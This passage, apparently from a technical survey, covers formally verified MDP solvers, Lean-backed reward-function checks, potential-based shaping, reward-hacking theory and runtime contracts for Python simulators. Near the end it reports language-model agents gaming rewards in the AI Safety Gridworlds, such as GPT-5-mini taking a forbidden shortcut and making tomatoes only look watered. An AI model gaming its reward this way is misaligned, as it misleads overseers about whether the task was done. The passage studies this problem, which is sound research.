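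Puterman's 1994 textbook, which the formalization follows, proves that this converges. The proof assumes that a single policy attains the maximum in every state at once. This is easy to justify for the ordinary operator, because the action chosen in one state doesn't affect the new value of another. In the Gauss-Seidel version, it does. Choosing "repair" for the working machine in the first round would lower its new value from 10 to 0, and the broken machine's update uses that value in the same round. The best choice for one state could therefore conceivably spoil the result for a later one.

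Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved that this never happens. Suppose a policy is the best possible for all states before s. Changing its action in s doesn't affect those states. Their new values enter the calculation for s only with non-negative weights, so making them as large as possible cannot lower the result for s. Choosing the best action in s therefore makes the policy best for all states up to and including s, and repeating this step covers every state.

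The textbook's convergence claim was true, but its proof was incomplete. The book also gave no proof that the policy returned at the end is close to optimal. To prove this, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had to change the algorithm's last step so that it chooses the policy with a Gauss-Seidel update instead of an ordinary one. Their proof doesn't cover the original last step, which may still give near-optimal policies.

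### Fast iterations and one verified iteration

Isabelle can turn suitable definitions into program code, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used this feature to export their solvers to Standard ML. The solvers use exact fractions because rounding errors would invalidate the guarantee. But the fractions get longer with every iteration, which slows the arithmetic.

The solvers were tested on 47 problems from a 2018 planning competition, with a limit of four hours and 4 GB of memory per problem. The discount factor was 0.95, and the value-iteration solvers had to find a policy whose return was within 0.05 of the best possible. To guarantee this, a solver may stop only when an iteration changes every value by less than 0.05 × (1 − 0.95)/(2 × 0.95), or about 0.0013. If it stopped once the changes fell below 0.05, its values could still be wrong by almost 1.

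The table adds up their results over the ten types of problem. PRISM and Storm are established but unverified tools.

| Solver | Arithmetic | Formal guarantee | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified value iteration | exact | yes | 24 |
| Verified Gauss-Seidel | exact | yes | 19 |
| Verified value iteration, adapted | floating-point | no | 41 |
| Fast unverified run, then verified value iteration | both | yes | 40 |
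| PRISM, value iteration | floating-point | no | 35 |
| Storm | exact | no | 29 |

Gauss-Seidel is normally the faster method, but it came out behind here because its fractions grow even within a single round.

The combination in the fourth row solves nearly as many problems as floating-point arithmetic alone, without losing the guarantee. An unverified Rust program does the iterations in floating-point arithmetic and passes its final values to the verified solver, which applies L once, exactly, and checks how much the values change. Suppose the Rust program returned 14.9 and 2.4 for the machine. One exact step gives 14.95 and 2.45, a change of 0.05, and with γ = 0.5 this proves that the resulting policy is within 0.1 of the best. If a bug made the program return 30 instead of 14.9, the exact step would give 19.48 and the check would fail. The verified solver would then keep iterating, as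 Schäffeler explains in his doctoral thesis, *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (2025). An error in the Rust program can therefore waste time but can't lead to a wrong answer.

### Environments too large to list

The exact solvers store every state in a table and, according to Schäffeler, handle up to hundreds of thousands of states. Many environments are far larger. For example, a network of 40 computers, each working or broken, has 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion.

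Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, verified an algorithm that doesn't list every state. Their example is a ring of computers, with the transitions described separately for each computer. A working computer keeps working with probability 0.9 if the computer before it works and 0.7 if that one is broken. The agent can restart one computer per step and earns a reward of 1 for each working computer. The algorithm approximates a state's value by a constant plus a weight for each working computer, so a ring of 19 computers needs 20 weights instead of 524,288 values.

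The program finds the weights using linear programs, which are optimization problems with linear constraints. An unverified solver solves them, and a verified checker confirms that each solution is optimal. The ring of 19 took 92 seconds, including 30 for the linear programs. For larger rings, the unverified solver failed to find an exact solution. The program handled a simpler, star-shaped network with 2⁴⁰ states in 45 seconds.

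However, a weighted sum may approximate the true values poorly, and nobody knows how poorly until the program has run. At the end, the program computes how far its values are from being a fixed point of L. The discount factor here is 0.9, so by the argument above, the best return can differ from the estimate by up to ten times that distance.

The formalization again exposed slips in the published algorithm. One definition left out some variables that affect the result, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz took this to be an oversight. The original paper also didn't discuss how to avoid name clashes between variables from different parts of a linear program.

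### Random programs as MDPs

Most authors write an environment as a program that makes random choices rather than as a table of probabilities, so someone has to translate the program into a form that a solver or prover can handle. *Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification* (Bøving and Matheja, 2026) examines this kind of translation for HeyVL, a language in which users write a random program together with the claim they want to prove about it. The tool caesar turns this into conditions for automatic solvers. The published translations had only informal correctness arguments, so Bøving and Matheja defined MDPs in Lean, gave random programs a meaning as MDPs, and proved several of the translations sound.

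While doing this, they improved the translation of loops. Under their refined rule, users no longer have to consider variables that the loop never changes, so the tool can verify some correct programs that it couldn't before. The original rule was weaker than necessary, but it didn't let anyone prove false claims.

One of their examples is a loop that tosses a coin and either halves a number y or subtracts 1 from it. They prove that the expected number of rounds is at most y plus its binary logarithm. The Lean proof takes about 11 lines, whereas with caesar the user must supply facts about logarithms, possibly as unproved assumptions.

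### A certified answer to the wrong problem

Schäffeler lists four sources of error in software for MDPs: programming mistakes, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faulty outside libraries. Verified solvers deal with all four, but they can't detect errors in the MDP itself.

Suppose the input file specifies that repairing the machine always succeeds, but real repairs succeed only 60% of the time. For the model in the file, the solver correctly reports best returns of 15 from the working state and 2.5 from the broken one, and it recommends repairing a broken machine. On the real machine, this certified policy earns 14 from the working state and −1 from the broken one. Never repairing would earn more, about 14.3 and 0.

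An error could also arise when the problem file is correct. In the 2023 experiments, an unverified program read the problem files and passed them to the solver. If that program swapped two probabilities, the solver would certify an answer to the wrong problem. Schäffeler names verified parsers and formal definitions of the modelling languages as future work.

A solver can still help find mistakes in an environment, because its output is easy to compare with expectations. For the small gridworld with swapped rewards, it would return a policy that avoids the goal, which the environment's author would notice immediately. This only works for mistakes that change the result in a way she recognizes, and in the repair example, 15 and 2.5 both look reasonable.

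MDPLib, a Lean library for MDPs, also has a small gap between its verified and tested code. It includes a verified function, `finVaR`, for value at risk, a measure of how bad a random return can get, but its documentation, *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean*, notes that the program in `Main.lean` tests a separate function, `computeVaR`. Suppose a return is 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. At risk level 0.1, the library's definition gives a value at risk of 10, because the probability of a return below 10 is at most 0.1. If `computeVaR` required that probability to be strictly less than 0.1, it would return 0. The proof about `finVaR` would still be valid, and the test would reveal the error only if its data included such a borderline case.

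## Checking reward functions before training with Lean-backed rules

A solver needs the whole environment as a Markov decision process, but many developers have only a Python simulator and a reward function. Sheridan's *goodhart* (2026), a Python tool, needs only a short description of the rewards, written by the developer. It checks this description against 44 fixed rules and prints warnings before training starts. Lean theorems back 24 of the rules.

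### What the rules look at

The description lists each source of reward with its size and type, such as a one-time reward for reaching the goal or a penalty at every step. It can also include the episode length, the discount factor and training settings such as the learning rate. Nineteen rules check for faults in the rewards, 13 check the training settings and four check the neural network's architecture. The remaining eight print hints about failures that can't be detected from the description.

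Sheridan's quickest example has a goal worth 1, a penalty of 0.01 per step and a limit of 500 steps. The tool reports a critical fault because dying beats surviving by a factor of 9.6. If we ignore discounting, an agent that wanders around for the whole episode loses 5, while one that dies on its first step loses only 0.01. An agent that hasn't yet found the goal therefore learns to die quickly.

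This warning may be a false alarm, because the three numbers leave out facts about the environment. With the same rewards in the 3-by-3 gridworld, nothing can kill the agent, and it can reach the goal in four steps for a return of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, so the rewards are fine. The quick command still prints the warning because its three inputs are the same. A fuller description can include the probability of dying, but whoever writes it has to get that probability right.

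### What Lean proves about a rule

The Lean files contain 103 theorems, none of which uses `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Sheridan sorts the links between rules and theorems into three levels of strength.

| Strength | Rules | What the theorem covers | What has no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 13 | The comparison that the Python check makes | That the Python code matches the theorem |
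| Grounded | 7 | The core of the comparison | The discounting and thresholds added in Python, and the match |
| Motivated | 4 | Why the problem matters | That the check finds the problem |

The other 20 rules have no theorem behind them.

"Verified" means that the Python check is a direct instance of the theorem. For example, a theorem might state that if going round a loop earns more than finishing, then finishing is not the best policy. The Python check compares the two amounts, and a reader can see that it matches the theorem. But Lean does not check the Python code, so all 103 theorems would still compile if someone accidentally swapped the two numbers. This is another case of the implementation gap, though the gap is small when the check is only a line or two long.

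For a grounded rule, the theorem might cover undiscounted totals, while the Python code discounts them and warns as soon as the loop earns half as much as the goal. The theorem then shows a real problem when the loop earns more than the goal, but it doesn't justify warning at half. A motivated rule is even weaker. Its theorem might prove that some rewards of a certain form mislead the agent, while the code only checks whether a reward has that form. Such a rule can flag harmless rewards and miss harmful ones without contradicting its theorem.

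All three strengths concern warnings. A reward function that produces no warnings may still be unsafe, and Sheridan lists several kinds of failure that the rules cannot detect.

### Rewards for progress

Environment designers often use reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress towards a distant goal, as in TorchLean's second gridworld. Careless shaping can change the task. In a well-known 1998 case, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal got a bonus for progress and learned to ride in circles, collecting it repeatedly.

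Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that never changes which policies are best. Choose any function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to each state. For each move from s to s′, add this to the reward:

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The cancellation that worked for the gridworld works in every finite environment. Over T steps, from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards are

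[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain. In an episode that never ends, γᵀ goes to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). No action can change this value, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

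If the episode ends, Φ has to be zero in the final state, which is easy to overlook in code. Suppose Φ is 10 minus the distance to the goal, and a pit next to the goal ends the episode. If the code computes Φ = 9 for the pit, an agent that falls in after T steps gets an extra 9γᵀ, which an agent that stays alive forever does not get.

Suppose instead that the shaping reward isn't of this form, and the agent gets +1 for each step towards the goal with no penalty for stepping back. It starts two steps from the goal, which gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. If it steps forward and back forever, it gets 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. If it walks straight to the goal, it gets only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, including the progress rewards.

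The table compares this with three other reward schemes. The last column uses Φ = minus the distance to the goal.

| Policy | No shaping | +1 forward, 0 back | +1 forward, −1 back | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Forward and back forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Potential-based shaping adds exactly 2 to every policy's return. Subtracting 1 for each step back also makes reaching the goal the best policy here, but pacing still has a small positive return because each penalty comes one step after the reward and is discounted more. With this penalty, the policies' returns shift by different amounts, which could change the best policy in another environment.

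Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping reward which is not potential-based changes the best policy in some environment. That environment need not be the author's own, as the "+1 forward, −1 back" column shows. A rule based on the converse can therefore only justify a warning, whereas the telescoping argument can prove that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

Sheridan formalized both directions in Lean, along with an extension to undiscounted returns. The tool has one rule for shaping loops and another for shaping that isn't potential-based. But it takes a description as input, so it can't check whether the Python code actually adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with zero at the end of the episode.

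### The CoastRunners loop

A well-known reward loop comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which OpenAI trained an agent to score points. According to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), the agent kept hitting targets that reappeared and never finished the race. It crashed, caught fire and drove backwards, but still scored about 20% more than human players.

The game is one of the built-in examples in goodhart, which reports a critical fault because the loop has an expected value of 800 and the goal only 100. The printed result does not show how the 800 was calculated, but a loop that earns 8 points every ten steps would produce it in a 1,000-step episode.

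With those numbers, discounting makes the comparison much closer. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 76, less than the 100 for an immediate finish. But the reward for finishing also shrinks the longer the race takes, so the loop is worth more if finishing takes 28 steps or more, as it would in any real race.

An author who sees this warning might raise the reward for finishing to 1,000. Finishing would then earn more than looping, but an agent may be able to do both. Without discounting, its best plan is to go round the loop until shortly before the time limit and then finish, which earns nearly 1,800. A rule that only compared the two totals would miss this. It would be safer to stop the targets from reappearing.

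The eight-to-one ratio shouldn't be read as a measurement of the game. The real agent beat human players by only 20%, presumably because people also hit targets on their way round the course. The example does show that the rule can detect the loop once someone has described it. Sheridan knew that the targets reappear and that a boat can circle among them because the failure was already famous. An author designing a new game would have to notice this herself before she could describe it, and she might then not need the tool.

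### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Reward functions can go wrong in ways other than loops. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied the general problem of training on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for what the designer wants. They call the proxy and the true reward function hackable, for a given set of policies, if one policy in the set has a higher return than another under the proxy but a lower return under the true reward.

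"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If one plan beats another on this proxy, it does so by at least 1, and the kitchen can add at most 1 to the other plan, so the owner never prefers the plan the proxy ranks lower.

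But this is true only if the robot never chooses at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. They score 0.5 and 0.4 under the proxy, but 0.5 and 1.4 under the owner's reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse robot higher, which makes it hackable once random choices are allowed.

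Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to every finite environment in which the agent may choose its actions at random. It shows that two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of each visit count times its reward. We can therefore picture each policy as a point and each reward function as a direction, with the return measuring how far the point lies in that direction. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small move increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. When the set of policies has room on all sides of some point, making that move from there leads to another policy in the set, and the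 two reward functions rank these two policies in opposite orders.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets are still large enough for the argument to apply.

The theorem causes a difficulty for goodhart's rule on proxy hackability. Hardly any reward function ranks all policies exactly as its author would, so a rule that applied the theorem literally would flag nearly everything. A useful rule has to be more selective, and the theorem provides no criterion for selecting. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward function is far from certain to be hacked. A dishwashing reward gives too low a rank to a policy that solves climate change, for example, but this matters little because a robot learning to wash dishes won't find that policy by accident.

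Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a narrower definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition as follows: the proxy is hackable if its best policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. CoastRunners seems to fit this well, with ordinary human play as the reference policy. But applying the definition requires the true reward and the proxy's best policy, and a description of the proxy contains neither.

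### A theorem that fails for two policies

Skalse and colleagues' second theorem is more encouraging. It concerns finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. As first printed, it states that if at least two policies in the set have different visit counts, then for every reward function there is a non-trivial one that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it, meaning the two don't rank all the policies identically.

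Suppose the set contains only policies A and B, and the original reward function ranks A above B. A second reward function that also ranks A above B is equivalent to the original. If it ranks B above A, the two are hackable, and if it gives both policies the same value, it is trivial. These are the only possibilities, so the theorem is false in this case. Sheridan found this case while formalizing the theorem, and proved in Lean that there must be at least three policies for a non-trivial second reward function to be neither equivalent to the original nor hackable with it.

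*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about agents that exploit errors in a model of the transitions, gives a more general correction by also requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. This excludes every set of two policies, since two points always lie on a line, and it excludes some larger sets too. For example, suppose an environment has one state and two buttons, and three policies press the left button with probability 0, 0.5 and 1. The policies' returns rise in that order if the left button gives more reward, fall if the right button does, and are equal if both give the same. No reward function has a useful partner here, even though there are three policies, because these are the only possible orderings.

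Both corrections therefore address the same flaw, though Sheridan's condition is necessary but not sufficient. The two agree if all the policies are deterministic and have different visit counts, because such policies are corners of the region of possible visit counts, and no three corners lie on one line. They can differ once the set includes random policies.

This also matters for reading the Lean version. As the two-button example shows, a theorem that every set of three or more policies has a useful partner would be false for returns as Skalse and colleagues define them. Lean would accept the theorem if the formal definition let a reward function assign any value to any policy, but it would then not be about those returns. Anyone relying on the formalization should check what it assumes besides the number of policies.

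The original proof gradually turns the first reward function into its opposite and stops when two policies first become equal in value. The corrected condition guarantees that this change can avoid trivial rewards. If the visit counts lie on a line, every gradual change from a reward to its opposite passes through a trivial reward, but otherwise there is a way to avoid them.

A corollary in the same paper has the same problem. It concerns simplifications, which are reward functions that give some policies equal value but never reverse a ranking or separate policies that were equal. According to the corollary, a non-trivial simplification exists whenever two or more policies all have different values. This fails for exactly two policies, because the only simplification makes them equal, which is trivial.

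None of this affects Theorem 1, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the omission as a minor oversight. Still, the omission is a little worse than the gap in Puterman's textbook, where the claim was true and only the proof was incomplete. Such errors can also be found without formalization, since the more general correction came with an ordinary written proof.

### How often are the warnings right?

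Sheridan's *Reward Failure Dataset* contains 213 descriptions of reward functions, 135 of documented failures and 78 of sound designs, from 134 papers published between 1983 and 2025. The entries cover fields from robot arms and driving to finance and nuclear fusion. Each records whether the design worked and how many critical warnings goodhart printed.

That is enough to calculate how many of the failures the tool detects and how many sound designs it wrongly flags, but neither the dataset's documentation nor the tool's gives either rate. We need both rates, because a tool that flagged every entry would detect all 135 failures and be correct on 63% of the entries.

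The share of failures in the dataset also matters because it affects what proportion of the tool's alarms are false. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool detected 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 20% of sound designs. In the dataset, about 89% of the flagged entries would be real failures. But if only one in ten reward functions in everyday use were faulty, the tool would flag 9 faulty and 18 sound ones out of every hundred, so two thirds of its alarms would be false.

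Even good rates on this dataset would be weak evidence, because Sheridan both wrote the rules and encoded the cases. Of the entries, 66 are the tool's built-in examples, 27 come from a catalogue of specification gaming, 27 are rewards that GPT-4 wrote in the Eureka project, and 93 come from other papers. Anyone encoding a documented failure knows what went wrong and can hardly avoid describing the reward in a way that makes the fault visible. Sheridan also decides which failures count as "structural" and which as "dynamic", so a detection rate for structural failures alone would depend on that decision.

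Sheridan records a reason for each encoding choice so that others can check it. Each entry also records what its encoding is based on, but one permitted value is "unverified folklore", which fits badly with the claim that every entry traces to an exact section or equation in a paper. A more convincing test would freeze the rules and have someone else describe new reward functions without knowing the training results.

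### What the description leaves out

The tool lets authors attach the description to a Python reward function. In Sheridan's example, a walking robot receives 1 per step for staying upright, plus 0.5 times its velocity, minus 0.001 times the sum of its squared actions. The description and the function share the three constants, so changing a constant updates both. According to the documentation, this prevents drift.

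It prevents drift in the constants but not in the formula. If someone changed the function to reward the square of the velocity, or dropped the velocity term by mistake, the description and the tool's report would stay the same. In the charging benchmark with the shrunken detour term, for example, a description that gave the term its weight of 1.0 would match the author's intent and show no problem.

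For some standard environments, goodhart can detect the reward structure automatically, which removes some opportunities for error. But only a person can fill in the description field that records whether a reward is intentional, because goodhart can't detect the author's purpose.

Missing rewards are harder to find than wrong ones. If a fusion controller gets no reward for keeping its magnetic coils in balance, the description may be entirely accurate and still omit the part that matters. Similarly, a program can satisfy a weak specification in Dafny, a language for verified programs, without doing anything useful. Sheridan includes the fusion case among those the rules can't catch, along with exploits of a physics engine, agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, and learned reward functions.

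A system could learn a sensible reward for games like CoastRunners from many similar games, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* points out that this can fail too. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road may conclude that leaving the road is never serious, and that mistake would not appear in any line of a reward description.

Reward and intended performance can differ widely, even in very small environments. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017, for language models. Some of these environments record both the observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. In Absent Supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward but only 13.39 on the hidden one, because it took a forbidden shortcut.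 In Tomato Watering, where the agent can make dry tomatoes look watered, it averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one.

In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile to collect its reward and then stepped back, much like the agent with the faulty progress reward. But GPT-5-mini's hidden score of 12.66 was higher than its observed score of 9.43, and both were far below the maximum, so the loop wasn't a good way to earn reward. The prompts also didn't tell the models what the task was. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so some of the poor performance came from not knowing the goal. But when they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, the gap between observed and hidden scores grew.

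An author could describe the Boat Race loop to a tool like goodhart, since the loop is a repeatable reward with too small a penalty for going back. Tomato Watering is harder to describe because its reward, one point for each watered tomato, is sensible, and the fault is in the environment's rule for which tomatoes look watered.

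## Python simulators behind a checked interface

Sheridan's tool reads a description of the rewards and never runs the simulator. The opposite approach is to run the simulator unchanged and check everything it sends. Most environments will probably stay in Python or C++, since few people want to rewrite a physics engine or an Atari emulator in Lean, and a wide range of libraries already works with Gymnasium, as *Gymnasium* (2024) describes. TorchLean can train an agent on a Gymnasium environment that has no formal definition. It checks each value it receives against a runtime contract, a list of conditions that the unverified program's output must meet.

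### How the connection works

The Python environment runs as a separate process, and the two programs exchange lines of JSON, a plain text format. TorchLean's *Gymnasium Bridge (Client)* and TorchLean's *Gymnasium Bridge (Session)* describe the steps:

1. Lean starts a Python helper script, which loads the environment.
2. Lean asks the script for the number of actions and the shape of an observation. If either differs from what the Lean training code expects, Lean ends the Python process and reports an error.
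3. Lean resets the environment and stores the first observation.
4. At each step, Lean sends the number of an action. The script runs the environment for one step and returns the next observation, the reward and the two flags for the end of an episode, `terminated` and `truncated`.
5. Lean combines this reply with the action and the stored observation into a full transition, and checks the transition against the contract.
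6. If the transition passes, it becomes training data. Lean then stores the new observation for the next step, or resets the environment if the episode has ended.

The contract has five settings, according to TorchLean's *RL Trust Boundary (External Rollouts)*. Two require the observation and the reward to be finite, which excludes infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of dividing zero by zero, for example). Two more set optional ranges for the numbers in the observation and for the reward. The fifth rejects any step with both end flags set. It is optional, since a task can end on the same step that the time limit runs out.

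TorchLean's parser also rejects values such as 1.5 where a whole number is required, instead of rounding them. The type of a checked transition fixes the observation's shape and guarantees that the action is one of the permitted numbers, which a Python dictionary's type does not. TorchLean sends even its own Lean gridworld through this checker, so the training code receives the same kind of data from Lean and Python environments.

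### From a passed check to a theorem

The checker is an ordinary program that returns either the transition or an error message. TorchLean's *RL Trust-Boundary Proofs* contains a theorem about it, which in outline looks like this:

```lean
theorem contractHolds_of_check_ok
    (h : checkTransition c obs next action reward term trunc = .ok t) :
    ContractHolds c t
```

Here `c` is the contract and `t` the transition. Lean's kernel checks the proof once, before training, and the theorem covers every transition that could arrive. A companion function runs the check and returns the transition with a proof that it meets the contract, so later code can require that proof as an input.

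Suppose the contract limits rewards to between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.99. Then every discounted return that the trainer computes from checked rewards is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Proving this requires no knowledge of the Python environment, because a reward outside the range, such as 7, would produce an error instead of entering the data. The bound on the repairable machine's return, by contrast, came from the machine's definition.

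The theorem also protects against mistakes in the checker. If someone removed the checker's upper limit on rewards, the theorem would become false. But it does not protect against a weak contract. With both finiteness checks off, no ranges and no condition on the flags, `ContractHolds` is true of every transition with the right shape and a valid action, so the theorem requires almost nothing.

Floating-point numbers cause two further complications. First, the kernel cannot reason about Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, so a passed check establishes only that the computer's comparison with the limit came out true. A conclusion about real numbers requires an extra assumption about the computer's arithmetic. Second, TorchLean checks values in Lean's standard 64-bit format and may convert them afterwards. A reward of 10³⁰⁰ is finite in 64 bits but far too large for 32, so it could pass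 the finiteness check and then become infinite when converted. Setting a reward range prevents this.

### CartPole and Pong

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. An observation is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. TorchLean's *PPO on Gymnasium CartPole (Executable Demo)* trains an agent on CartPole and checks every step.

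The second example is the Atari game Pong, in which an observation can be either the picture on the screen or the console's memory. The memory has 128 bytes, according to the Farama Foundation, while a color picture has 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800 numbers. TorchLean's *PPO on Atari Pong (RAM Observations) (Executable Demo)* uses the memory because sending pictures as lines of JSON is too slow for training.

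The table shows what the contract does with some possible faults.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| CartPole: the pole's angle is NaN | Rejected: not finite |
| CartPole: three numbers arrive instead of four | Rejected: wrong shape |
| Pong: a byte of 200 arrives as −56 | Rejected: below 0 |
| Pong: the script has already divided every byte by 255 | Accepted: 0 to 1 lies within 0 to 255 |
| CartPole: left and right are exchanged | Accepted: both are valid actions |
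| CartPole: gravity has half its proper strength | Accepted |
| Pong: the agent gets the point when the opponent scores | Accepted |

The rejected byte is a typical conversion error, which occurs when a program reads an unsigned byte as signed. The first accepted fault is also a conversion error, similar to the one in the charging benchmark, where the code scaled the detour term twice.

The contract sets a single range for all the numbers in an observation, which suits Pong better than CartPole. If an author chose −5 to 5 to make room for CartPole's speeds, the checker would also accept a pole angle of 3 radians, at which the pole hangs almost straight down.

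TorchLean states that the contract doesn't prove that the Atari emulator or the Python wrappers are correct, or that the environment is a Markov decision process. For example, a wrapper could remove the two speeds from CartPole's observations. If the contract expects two numbers, every transition passes, but a pole at a given angle may be rising or falling, so the observation no longer determines what happens next. The theorems about Markov decision processes then don't apply if we treat the observation as the state.

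George and colleagues use three terms for these differences. "Proved" refers to a Lean theorem, "checked" to something a Lean program has confirmed for particular data, and "boundary" to outside software used under a stated assumption. CartPole's physics is a boundary, and its transitions are checked. The only thing proved about the transitions is that if the check passes, the contract holds.

### Faults that a learning curve hides

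Neither demo shows how often values go wrong between an environment and the trainer, or who would notice. TorchLean's *PPO Atari Pong RAM Artifacts* explains that the Pong demo tests the connection and isn't a tuned agent. Gou and Lu (2026) provide better evidence in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, where they introduced faults on purpose. Their protocol, PlugRL, lets an environment exchange messages with a trainer in another process or on another machine. They define a boundary fault as any difference between what the trainer sent and what the environment received, or between what the environment returned and what the trainer received.

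They trained agents with PPO on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), running on two legs (HalfCheetah), hopping on one leg (Hopper), and pushing an object with a seven-joint arm (Pusher). The trainer ran several copies of each environment at once. In each faulty run, the environment-side program changed one kind of value in one way.

| What changed | How | Faults |
|---|---|---|
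| Observation | zeros, the previous step's value, another copy's value, or rounding to 16 bits | 4 |
| Action | the same four, or clipping to half the range | 5 |
| Reward | the same four | 4 |
| Last observation of an episode | the same four | 4 |
| End of an episode | invented, left out at a time limit, or a time limit reported as termination | 3 |
| A whole step | skipped, with a made-up reply | 1 |

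That makes 21 faults. Hopper has two more because its episodes also end when the robot falls, and that ending can be dropped or reported as a time limit. In separate runs, each fault affected one value in the whole run, 1% of values, or all values. Pendulum was also tested at 0.1% and 10%. With three random seeds per setting, there were 900 runs in total.

Most researchers would look at the learning curve first, and Gou and Lu tried two checks based on it. The first required the average return to rise by a fixed amount during training. The second required the final return to lie within three standard deviations of the mean of ten fault-free runs. When a fault affected at most 10% of values, the first check caught no more than one faulty run in ten on any task. When every value was wrong, it caught between 33% and 48%. The second check caught at most 21% of faulty runs unless every value was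 wrong.

The checks missed some faults that sound drastic. On Pendulum, when every observation was one step out of date, the first check detected the fault in none of the three runs and the second detected it in one. When every reward arrived one step late, neither check detected the fault in any run.

Training is so sensitive to small changes that normal variation between runs hides the faults. Changing a single value on HalfCheetah moved the final return by a median of 85, but the returns of fault-free runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 146. The second check would therefore accept any return within about 440 of the mean.

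The curve can also be misleading. When every reward on Pendulum was replaced by zero, the log showed a return of 0, the best possible score, though the policies actually scored between −1196 and −1639. Both checks caught these runs.

Testing the finished policy on a clean copy of the environment caught few of the faults that the curve checks had missed. Of the 728 runs with a boundary fault that passed both curve checks, 723 produced policies no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones, so most of these faults did the policy no harm that the test could detect. They still damaged the record of the experiment. In 888 of the 900 runs, the final weights differed from those of the fault-free run with the same seed, and faults in the rewards also changed the returns in the log. If a researcher compares two algorithms and only one runs with such a fault, she may mistake the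 fault's effect for a difference between the algorithms.

This favorable result may not extend to other tasks. The four tested tasks all give rewards throughout an episode, so the agent can lose one reward and still learn from the rest. In a task that gives a reward only when the agent reaches a goal, losing the last reward leaves the agent with none for that episode. Gou and Lu mention that their finding may not hold for sparse rewards, long episodes, images or real robots.

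### Wrong values inside the permitted range

Gou and Lu did not test TorchLean. Its contract requires numbered actions, while their four tasks use continuous ones. But they note that range and NaN checks would accept a stale or rounded value. Such a value can still be a number within the allowed range.

The range check accepts a stale value, one that the environment sent a step earlier, because the value passed then and the range hasn't changed. It also accepts a value from another copy of the environment, because that copy uses the same range.

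Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if x lies between the limits a and b, the rounded x lies between the rounded a and the rounded b. Limits such as 0 and 255 have exact 16-bit forms, so rounding leaves them unchanged and the rounded x stays between them. A cart speed of 1.2345 becomes 1.234375, which is inaccurate but still within the allowed range. A value could round to outside the limits only if it is right next to a limit that has no exact 16-bit form.

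The other faults also pass the checks. Zero is a legal reward on Pendulum, and an invented ending sets only one flag. The checker cannot detect a change to the action because it receives the action that Lean sent, not the one that the environment carried out. Apart from the rare rounding case, a contract with TorchLean's five conditions would therefore accept all 21 faults if zero lies within its ranges.

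A contract could check more, and TorchLean names stronger Gymnasium contracts as a possible extension. Pendulum's observation contains the angle's cosine and sine, along with the angular speed. The squares of the cosine and sine must add up to 1, so a contract that checked this would reject an observation of all zeros. A stale observation would pass that check, but a contract that compared neighboring steps could catch it, because the simulator changes the angle by 0.05 times the new angular speed at each step. If the pendulum is turning at 2 radians per second and the trainer receives the previous observation again, the angle should have changed by 0.1 radians but hasn't, so the contract would reject the observation. Whoever writes such a contract needs to know the simulator's equations, much as a monitor for a real car needs a physical model, and each added condition repeats a little more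 of the environment in Lean.

### Two records of every step

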